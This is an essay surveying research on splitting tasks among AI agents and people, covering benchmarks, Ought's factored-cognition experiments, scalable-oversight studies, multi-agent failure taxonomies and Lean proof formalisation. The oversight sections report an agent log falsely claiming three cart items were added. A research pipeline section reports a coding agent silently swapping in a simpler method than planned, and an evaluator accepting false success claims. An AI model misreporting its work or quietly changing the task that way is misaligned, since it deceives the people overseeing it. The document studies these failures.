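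| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | Plan as a sequence | Plan as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.2 (396) | 92.3 (2,443) | 90.7 (1,943) |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 50.7 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.1 (4,330) |
| HumanEval, short programs | 86.3 (725) | 83.2 (7,887) | 84.0 (3,857) |
| HotpotQA, questions about several documents | 63.0 (1,467) | 63.2 (8,255) | 65.5 (6,600) |
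| Story using answers to 5 trivia questions | 49.8 (591) | 62.8 (8,630) | 64.6 (3,432) |
| Story using answers to 10 trivia questions | 51.2 (816) | 54.2 (18,784) | 64.1 (6,596) |

On school mathematics, planning as a sequence used about six times as many tokens and was slightly less accurate. On competition mathematics, it used twelve times as many tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Much of this token use is repetition, because each call receives the original question and the results so far. A graph plan used fewer tokens than a sequence on every task and usually needed fewer calls.

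The stories were the clear exception. The model had to write one story that included the answers to several trivia questions, and its score was the share of correct answers that appeared in the story. The questions don't depend on each other, so each can be answered in its own call, like the separate searches in financial analysis. With ten questions, a graph plan scored 10 points higher than a sequence and used about a third as many tokens.

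The methods used different amounts of computation in every comparison. On GSM8K, a vote among six step-by-step solutions would use about as much computation as planned execution, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. The difference matters most for the stories, where some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

### Strong solvers and weak decomposers

Most of these systems have separate roles for planning and doing, so researchers can also give each role a different model. Favreau and colleagues kept the frontier model in the role that decides what to do and used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weights model, in all the others. The success rate was 79.4%, compared with 78.9% with the frontier model in every role, so a small model could plan these tasks well enough. When a small model also made the decisions, success fell to 10%.

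Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A larger solver improved accuracy much more than a larger decomposer did.

A weak decomposer did more harm on web research. Kim and colleagues tested centralized teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. In all three model families, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did slightly better than the reverse. But with OpenAI's and Google's models, the teams with a weak orchestrator still scored 13 or 14 points below an all-strong team. With Anthropic's, the difference was one point.

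The phone tasks may be easier to delegate to a small model because the instructions already state what to do, and because Minitap makes a new plan when a subgoal fails. Working out what to look for on the web is harder to delegate.

### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

The gain from splitting has to shrink as models come close to mastering a task, because a model that already completes 95% of a set of tasks can gain at most five percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping much earlier, once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

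Their statistical evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Under a stricter test, which allows for results on the same benchmark being related, the result that bears on shrinking gains could be due to chance (p = 0.105). They say their finding holds up under this test, but the result that does is that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. Favreau and colleagues' phone tasks are also a clear counterexample, since splitting helped by 26 points although the undivided agent already succeeded on 53%.

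Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The table gives the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

| Model | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 |

On this benchmark, centralized teams averaged about 8 points more than single agents with the three newer models, but there was almost no average difference with the nine older ones. The sample was only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the three newer models had the same score on a general index of ability, and the two that did worse alone gained the most from a team. A model's score alone on a particular task may therefore predict how much a team will help better than its general ability does.

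Kim and colleagues' formula for choosing an arrangement did worse in the same test. It had picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back from the original data, but for all three newer models it picked the hybrid team, which was never the best.

None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026 as agents. AndroidWorld comes closest to showing what happens as systems improve. Minitap completed an average of 98% of the full set of 116 tasks after many changes to its rules, tools and checks, using the same models as before. Favreau and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation on this version, so it is unclear whether the improved checks made the split less important or depend on it.

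### Which tasks gain from a split

Independence between the parts is the best predictor that splitting a task will help. Financial analysis and the trivia stories both divide into questions a solver can answer independently, and results on both improved a great deal. A fixed order of steps is a less reliable sign that splitting will hurt. PlanCraft tasks and phone tasks both have to be done in order, but splitting halved the success rate on PlanCraft and raised it by half on the phone tasks.

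Task length probably explains part of this difference. Many PlanCraft tasks and the web forms on which Minitap's split didn't help need only a few actions, so coordination can take more effort than the work itself. The two systems also divide the work differently. A PlanCraft team shares out the steps, whereas in Minitap one agent decides every next step and the others support it. No study has compared the two kinds of split on the same task.

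The number of tools predicts the result less well. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, but this pattern also disappeared under their stricter test. On Workbench, which had the most tools, decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent.

Knowing where an undivided agent goes wrong also helps a builder decide how to split the task. In the VAT task, separating the first two subtasks from the rest removed the errors over which country's rules applied, while the finest split made the last subtask harder. A builder can find the undivided agent's errors by running it on cases with known answers, which takes less work than building several teams and comparing them.

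Liu and colleagues had the model choose a method for each task, rate its confidence in the answer, and try another method if the rating was too low. On questions about several documents, this matched the score of a graph plan with a quarter of the tokens. On the stories with ten trivia questions, it scored 55.7, compared with 64.1 for a graph plan. The model averaged fewer than two calls per story, so it must usually have left the task whole, even though this was one of the tasks that gained most from being split.

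## Experiments with people who see only one part

Alignment researchers first tested task splitting on people because, in 2018, language models weren't capable enough. Iterated amplification and debate both depend on someone solving or judging small pieces of a problem without seeing the whole. If careful people with little context can't solve or check a task in pieces, oversight methods that rely on splitting may not work either.

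*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a nonprofit research lab that ran most of these experiments, explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 smaller questions to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can call on 100 more. Two levels of copies would put about 2,500 hours of thinking into the answer, and three levels about 250,000, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

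The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that people can solve complex intellectual tasks by repeatedly dividing them into subtasks that are self-contained and easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing anything about the larger task. For example, a person working on part of a physics problem shouldn't need to know that it is about physics. This is much stricter than ordinary teamwork, where everyone knows what the team is trying to do. The hardest test is probably problems that people normally solve only after building up knowledge over time. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has spent weeks learning concepts that nobody could learn in 15 minutes.

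Debate requires only that a right answer has some tree of supporting claims whose smallest claims a judge can verify, because the debaters can supply the tree. Solving a problem in pieces also requires the workers to find a good way to split it themselves. People who fail to solve problems in pieces may therefore still be able to check answers in pieces.

### Solving problems in relay

In late 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematics problems that usually need a short program. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a code editor, then handed everything to someone who hadn't seen any of it. The organisers estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

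By the time of Ought's first report, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total. They had solved four. This doesn't clearly show that the approach failed, because the average problem received only about 70 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 received less than 50 minutes. A single programmer might not have finished many of them in that time either. The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, and some participants couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions.

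The records of individual problems are more informative. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it. The longest chain had 41 players, and its final code still had a mistake in one line. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and the program, which was too much for ten minutes. Players who didn't know each other also couldn't be confident that earlier code was right.

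Players made more progress when the previous player left them a task that made sense by itself. For example, one problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Ought found it helpful for players to spend part of their turn planning the next player's turn, and to write tests for the parts they had finished. Players often needed several attempts to learn this, because they first tried to get as far as they could on the problem itself.

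Ought also tried a stricter arrangement: people divided questions into a tree of subquestions, and each person saw only one of them. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds per subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The organisers thought the time limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would work better. They expected that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but didn't think the sessions had tested the hardest part of the hypothesis.

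### Checking an argument one step at a time

The most careful of these experiments studied checking. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then used subclaims and short quotes from the review to build the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert who had read the review picked quotes that undermined each step.

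This gave a *claim tree* in three versions. The depth 0 version contained only the claim. Depth 1 added quotes for and against it, and depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotes. The judges never saw the review, and each judgement concerned a single step. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given its quotes.

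Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgements in all. At least four people judged each step. The researchers took a percentile of the estimates for each step, such as the median, and rejected the whole claim if any step fell below a cutoff.

The table shows the results with the percentile and cutoff that suited each depth best. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. (The first two rows include two extra trees.)

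| Version | Claims accepted | True claims among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, claim only | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, with quotes | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, with subclaims and quotes | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right in 20 of 51 cases. Judges who saw steps of the argument did better, so people without the full context could detect some bad arguments. But the difference between depth 1 and depth 2 is too small to show that the extra level helped.

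The results are also fragile. The researchers chose the percentiles and cutoffs after seeing the data, and most other choices worked worse. At depth 2, the best setting took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and rejected the step if that estimate was below 23%, so one very doubtful judge could in effect veto a claim. With the median estimate and a cutoff of 75%, precision fell to 0.60, recall to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55. The best precision, 0.91, is based on only 11 accepted claims, and one more mistake among them would have reduced it to 0.82.

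A veto worked better than an average because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Averaging more judges wouldn't remove this shared tendency to believe claims, just as taking a model's most common answer doesn't help when that answer is wrong. Individual judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most oversight proposals assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but judges here often couldn't, even for steps of a few hundred characters.

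Rejecting a claim for one weak step also rules out more true claims as trees grow. The depth-2 trees averaged about four steps, and the method accepted 42% of the true claims. If judges' errors were independent, each step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a 20-step tree for a true claim would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually work better, but they could only if smaller steps were also much easier to judge.

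### Evidence that wasn't there

Ought examined nine false claims that passed at a middle setting. In eight of them, judges did not notice that part of a claim had no evidence.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The four subclaims were that he stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited to see it spread despite the ban. None of these shows that he was glad about the *political statement*, though together they look convincing. He was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

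The second expert knew this but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no sentence in the review states what the argument left out. Judges missed the flaw even though it was easier to find than those in obfuscated arguments, which neither side can locate. They might have caught it if the second expert had been allowed to write an objection in plain words.

Short quotes caused another problem, because they could be misleading out of context. One argument that a film was about high-school activists was based on the review's references to "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Someone reading the whole review would have realised this, but the clues were too scattered to quote in a rebuttal, which was limited to 200 characters.

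Ought acknowledges other weaknesses in the experiment. Its staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited trees of depth 2. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, although the researchers tried to prevent this and discarded judgements from people who said it had influenced them.

### Summarising a book from its parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a task people want done, summarizing books. The OpenAI team used GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they had to split each book. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but the study is still a rare test of whether feedback on parts of a task produces a good overall result.

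Ordinary software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book, usually after three rounds of combining. Each call also included earlier summaries from the same level, to give the model some context from the story so far.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that step. At the higher levels that text was itself a set of summaries, so a rater could approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake. But a single small task was more than 50 times faster than working on a whole book, which took over 12 hours to read and another hour to summarise.

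To test the final summaries, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which the model hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summary and rated the others from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 a little over 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than people's summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in them.

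Some mistakes came from the split itself. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Mystery novels are even harder, because a detail may become important only 200 pages later. Slowly growing resentment can also disappear if each sign of it is too small to include in a passage summary. Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters look back at the original text, which would correct the mistake about the marriage proposal but wouldn't help much with hints that nobody thought to look up.

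### What small trials can settle

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that these experiments had been unnecessary, because companies already show how badly people divide intellectual work. He said his argument was deliberately one-sided and his considered view was kinder. He argued that large organisations struggle even when most of their members mean well, because coordination is scarce and one person's work can rarely be separated cleanly from another's.

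One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. The business owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, and people have had good reasons for centuries to make such pairs work well. Wentworth would still expect a better contract from an owner who is also a lawyer. A researcher who agreed with him had seen the same thing in engineering, where the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the software, which only someone who understood both would think of.

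Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line. But he argues that in alignment, nearly every subproblem would need to divide well, because one that doesn't can spoil the result.

He also expects large trees to favor persuasive answers over correct ones. Even if everyone is honest, someone near the bottom might send up an alarming but mistaken argument, and the people above may pass it on because it sounds important. The more people there are, the more such arguments compete to reach the top.

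The replies mostly concern differences between companies and copies of an AI model. Copies could all have the same goal, while much of economics attributes inefficiency to people's conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. He was more receptive to the point that a designer could work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. But he thought that if the whole case depended on this, someone should urgently test such procedures on people.

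Another reply is that trials with a few dozen volunteers working in ten-minute turns can't show what very large trees of workers could do. Suppose a model learns to imitate a worker with two helpers, and copies of the improved model then serve as the helpers in the next round. After 100 rounds, the model approximates a tree of about 2^100 workers, or 10^30. That many workers could try huge numbers of possible decompositions, so they wouldn't have to think of a good one straight away.

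This is a fair objection to treating the trials as a refutation, but it isn't evidence that the large tree would work. Wentworth replied that organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend an idea by supposing it starts working at a size nobody can test. Training would also only approximate the tree, and nobody knows how closely.

The relay results do little to settle the dispute, because both sides expected them. One of Wentworth's critics had predicted that a particular problem would take a relay team over 50 times as long as one person working alone, but he thought 30-minute turns would go much better.

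The trials matter more than the argument about 10^30 workers to someone building an agent out of tens or thousands of calls. Some of their findings won't carry over to agents, since a model can read ten pages of notes in seconds. The mistake that persisted through 41 programmers is more worrying, because agents also build on earlier work without questioning it, as the later workers did with false records in Santos's VAT experiment.

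### People checking the work of agents

More recent studies have people check what an AI agent did, usually with access to both its steps and its result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two of them.

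The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. In the third study, a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display. With 12 participants these are rough estimates, but they suggest a list of steps can reassure people without helping them check.

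Checking partway through can still save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. The agent paused for confirmation at points set by a formula that balanced the time a check takes against the work an unnoticed error would waste. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checks partway through. As with the subassemblies of Simon's watchmaker Hora, less work is lost when something goes wrong. The saving depends on people noticing the error when the agent pauses, which was often hard in the aquarium task.

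In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an agent had done a task correctly. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the steps were wrong in both of their sessions. Among participants who could see a record of the steps, those who compared it with the output were right in 11 of 13. One person who was fooled had seen three CVs in a folder and three entries in the agent's spreadsheet, and assumed that the agent had assessed them properly. The participants chose how to check, so the thorough ones may have been better at checking. Even so, the successful ones compared the parts with the whole, which Ought's judges couldn't do.

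That option isn't available when nobody understands the whole. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways for people to oversee a model on questions where the model probably knew everything they did. None worked better than just letting people discuss the question with the model, and the researchers knew of no published test in which any oversight method had done so with human judges and a modern frontier model.

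*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a more modest use for people who each know only one part. An expert who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one in their own field. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. On average, the expert will rule out a third of the system's wrong answers and none of its correct ones. So if experts rule out the system's answer on 10% of questions, the system is wrong on about 30%. Experts can therefore estimate how often the system is right without knowing the correct answers, but an answer they don't rule out could still be one of the other two wrong options.

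## Agent systems in use and machine-checked proofs

Logs of working agents cover far more tasks than any experiment, including many that somebody needed done. But nobody chooses at random which tasks to split. Agents may split the larger or more unusual ones, and a log rarely contains an undivided attempt at the same task for comparison.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) used logs from 7,244 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, to test whether agents delegate work to helpers more often as a task grows. Sessions with more tool calls included more delegation, but a session that delegates also logs its helper's calls, which makes it look longer. Counting only the calls before the first delegation reversed the result, but that count is misleading too, because a session that delegates at its third call is counted as three calls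 long, however long it actually runs.

A fairer test compares sessions at the same point, using only what had happened by then. In that test, doubling the material in an agent's context lowered the odds of delegating by about 3%. When agents delegated, they mostly did so near the start, not when their context filled up.

### How many findings reach the top

Rong He mainly asks how much of what agents find reaches the final answer. In He's model, agents form a tree. Those at the bottom collect findings, such as a fact or a test result, and each agent above them summarises what it receives and passes the summary up. The agent at the top writes the answer.

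Suppose an agent that receives b items keeps any one of them with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

C is the chance that an agent keeps a finding when it receives no others. The crowding exponent δ measures how fast that chance falls as more findings share the same space. A single agent that receives all N findings therefore keeps N × r(N) = C × N^(1−δ) of them on average, where r(N) is the chance that it keeps each one.

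With an added layer, √N agents each summarise √N findings for the top agent. A finding has to survive two summaries, which happens with probability r(√N)² = C² × N^(−δ), so the expected number in the final answer is C² × N^(1−δ). Each context is smaller and loses less to crowding, but every finding passes through two of them. The two crowding factors multiply to N^(−δ), the same as in one large context, so the only change is an extra factor of C. With k layers, the expected number is C^k × N^(1−δ).

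One item going in can't produce more than one coming out, so C is at most 1 and adding layers of agents can't increase the number of findings kept. Rong He estimates C at 0.571 and δ at 0.34. With these values, a single agent given 100 findings keeps about 12. If ten agents work under a top agent, each keeps 2.6 of its ten findings, 26 in all, and the top agent keeps about 6.8 of those in its summary.

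Each extra layer also needs instructions, which the agents below may misunderstand. Rong He puts the chance that an agent understands them at 0.939, which lowers the 6.8 to 6.4. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the yield by 0.536 (0.571 × 0.939), so two layers deliver 54% of what a single agent does, three 29% and four 15%.

The result changes if agents lose almost nothing from small batches. Suppose an agent keeps everything when it receives up to eight items, but never keeps more than eight. One agent given 64 findings would keep only eight, but eight agents given eight findings each could pass them all on, and a top agent reading their eight summaries would keep all 64. However, the model counts a summary as one item however much it contains, and a real agent might struggle to keep 64 findings even when they arrive in eight summaries.

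### Where the constants come from

Rong He took the value of C from web searches in the records of 600 runs in which a research agent answered questions from public collections. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57.1% of the time. Rong He acknowledges that this differs from one agent summarising another's report, and that it counts a finding as lost even when the agent sensibly ignored a useless page.

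In the same records, agents that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. Hard questions might cause both more searching and more use of sources, so Rong He also compared individual links that arrived with similar numbers of chances left to open them. With 6 to 12 chances left, agents used 11.5% of the links that arrived when they had seen 5 to 15 others, but only 3.0% of those that arrived when they had seen more than 250. This comparison gives a crowding exponent of δ = 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.38.

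No single curve fits all of these observations. In the turn right after a search, the agent mentioned about a third of the results whether it had received five or 41. The crowding appeared later, as the context filled. The formula combines a measure of the next turn with a measure of a whole run, so its exact numbers are not very reliable. Its direction is more reliable, because even if agents kept a third of every batch regardless of size, one layer would deliver a third of the findings and two layers a ninth.

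The 0.939 estimate for understood briefs is the weakest of the three. It comes from 1,012 benchmark runs of multi-agent systems, but nearly all the information is from one framework, because the others had too few runs or hardly varied in their number of handoffs. Counting fewer kinds of mistake as misunderstandings raises the figure to 0.977. The model also treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the helper would usually return something useful.

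### Protecting the top agent from errors

Rong He's reason for using layers, even if they lose findings, is that the top agent's context lasts for the whole task. An error in that context stays, while one in a helper's context can disappear when the helper finishes. Deleting something from the top agent's context is expensive, because the provider stores the processed text and has to reprocess everything after the deletion.

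Suppose 2% of items are wrong. An agent that reads 100 findings has a 13% chance of reading no errors (0.98^100). If it reads ten summaries instead, the chance is 82%, but summarizing also loses some findings. When the model includes both effects, the best number of layers is two for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and four for a million, so even enormous tasks would not need many layers.

This assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. In the example above, the ten summaries contain 26 findings. If each finding still has a 2% chance of being wrong, the top agent has only a 59% chance of reading no errors. Santos's VAT experiment also gives a practical reason for doubt, because false records passed from worker to worker and did more damage in the split systems. Rong He also accepts that one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't ruin a task, though in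 the model it counts as a complete failure.

Cost may be the better argument for splitting. An agent rereads its context at every step, and splitting keeps each context short. In the coding sessions, the total number of input tokens grew as the number of rounds to the power 1.39. Rong He calculates that two layers deliver more findings than one agent for the same spending once a task needs about 403 findings. The median session had 22 tool results with Claude Code and 40 with Codex, so most sessions were far below that size.

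Agents delegated in 7.8% of sessions. Under the model without costs, 70% of sessions should have used layers. With costs included, the share is between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the constants. That range includes the observed 7.8% but is too wide to confirm the model. It also doesn't show whether agents delegated in the sessions where they should have.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the mistakes multi-agent systems make in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* With six expert annotators, they studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories, and they later released 1,642 annotated records, or traces.

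The table's shares of failures come from the earlier analysis, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them. The last column is Rong He's count of the traces, out of 1,642, that contain at least one failure in the category.

| Category | Example | Share of failures, early analysis | Traces affected, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task specification | An agent disobeys the task description | 41.8% | 58.1% |
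| Coordination | An agent ignores what another agent told it | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| Checking | No agent checks the result properly | 21.3% | 55.2% |

About three quarters of the traces contain at least one failure, and many contain several kinds, so checking failures can make up only a fifth of all failures in one column but affect more than half of the traces in the other.

Of the three categories, only coordination failures require more than one agent. A single agent can also disobey its instructions or skip a check, so not all three can be blamed on splitting. But splitting could make misreadings more common, because each agent has its own instructions to misread. Testing this would require comparing the traces with runs of the same tasks without splitting. Cemri and colleagues note that these systems often perform only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks, which is consistent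 with splitting adding about as many problems as it removes. The systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models probably make some of these mistakes less often.

According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), all the systems in MAST had a shared workspace and an orchestrator. When agents work for different people and keep private information, new failures appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. Familiar mistakes, such as failing to ask for clarification, also become more serious.

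Commercial systems also have more mundane problems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries.

### Six agents and four research projects

The case report *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes failures in more detail than traces, which reduce each failure to a label. Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents to carry out machine learning research. The agents generated ideas, proposed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. All six used Gemini 2.5 Pro and exchanged work through shared files. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments.

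Three of the four projects failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for work with AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People still chose among the ideas, stopped most failed experiments and helped edit the paper.

One failed project was meant to combine two methods for planning in a simulated world. When training ran into time limits with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. The new program might have worked, but it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it contributed to all three failures. In another project, the plan itself was wrong because it called for training on a fixed set of data, although the chosen method has to learn by interacting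 with its environment.

The later agents didn't reliably catch such problems. The evaluating agent relied on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs, so it accepted claims of success when the experiment had plainly failed. The agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline method scored 95% below its published results, which made any comparison meaningless. During writing, the pipeline tended to drop the original idea and use only recent files, and one draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

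Trehan and Chopra recommend checking the raw data at every stage and writing code in a separate step from running it. Both suggestions are sensible, but the researchers didn't test the pipeline with and without them. They also didn't have a single agent attempt the same four projects, so it is unclear whether an agent that kept the whole project in one context would have stayed closer to the original idea or drifted in the same way.

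### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two companies drew opposite lessons from building such systems. Anthropic described the research system behind the 90.2% gain mentioned earlier, which used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. The gain was measured against a single Opus 4 agent. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems.

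In Cognition's example, one subagent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. Each makes reasonable choices about style that it never writes down, so the background looks like Super Mario and the bird doesn't look like a game character. Sending both subagents the original request doesn't fix this, because neither can see the other's choices. Cognition therefore recommended using one agent with one continuous context, and a separate model to compress the history when it gets too long.

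Much of the gain Anthropic reported could come from doing more searching rather than from splitting the task. Its multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the system used roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online.

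Anthropic and Cognition disagree less than their advice suggests. Anthropic said that tasks where every agent needs the same context suit a team of agents poorly, and that most coding work has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Cognition was writing mainly about that kind of work. Anthropic's design suits tasks such as finding ten product prices, and Cognition's suits tasks such as designing one game.

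Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger team project in which Cognition's worry proved justified. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team gave them a shared map of the remaining work. They also had the advantage that a machine could check every part of the task, which is not true of a research report or a game.

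### Why checked lemmas give a checked theorem

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a program checks. Mathematicians usually divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that together establish the theorem. Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One lemma could be that n² + n = n(n + 1), and another that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even.

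The third task is to prove that the theorem follows from the two lemmas. Lean treats this proof as a function that takes proofs of the lemmas and returns a proof of the theorem, so once both lemmas are proved exactly as stated, the theorem is proved too. Lean therefore checks the step that combines the lemmas as strictly as it checks the lemmas themselves, whereas in the systems above an agent only writes a summary.

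This also exposes anything the decomposer has left out. In Lean, nobody could prove that the earlier trip stays within its €600 budget from limits of €350 on the flight and €400 on the hotel, because those only guarantee a total of at most €750. The proof would fail before anyone booked anything.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets many agents work this way. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming lemmas that nobody has proved yet. Each open lemma then becomes a separate problem that another agent can solve without loading the rest of the project. When the last lemma is proved, the platform automatically marks the theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a lemma can't change after one agent relies on it and before another proves it.

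A bad decomposition can waste effort here, but it can't produce a false theorem. In one project, an agent based part of its proof on a lemma that left out a boundary condition. Another agent proved the lemma false. The first agent then added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof. People using Prove2Me therefore check only the main theorem, its definitions and a short list of milestones, and let agents invent any other lemmas.

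The checker also makes retries unusually effective. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. For a proof checker, the share of wrong answers accepted, α in the earlier formula for imperfect checks, is practically zero.

Chen and colleagues' records show why it is hard to attribute a result to decomposition. On Prove2Me, six agents translated a textbook on decision algorithms into 151,000 lines of Lean, using two people's consumer subscriptions at a cost of about $400. An earlier project outside the platform had used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook. But the newer project used stronger models and a different book, and the two costs were calculated differently. Chen and colleagues say they would need to keep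 the model fixed and change only the platform to isolate the platform's effect.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and other mathematicians took months to check it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version that Lean could check. According to Anthropic, the agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote none of the proof.

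The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. The agents used Prove2Me's graph of theorem statements to decide what to prove next, so no agent had to remember the whole project. They had to divide the work into far finer parts than any human proof does, but they didn't have to discover the overall plan, because they followed a published account of Wiles's argument.

Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes some of their notes from the run. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms. That evening, an agent caught another false statement that a reviewer had approved. Lean would never have accepted a proof of either statement,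 so the theorem's correctness didn't depend on these reviews, but they kept agents from spending time trying to prove false statements.

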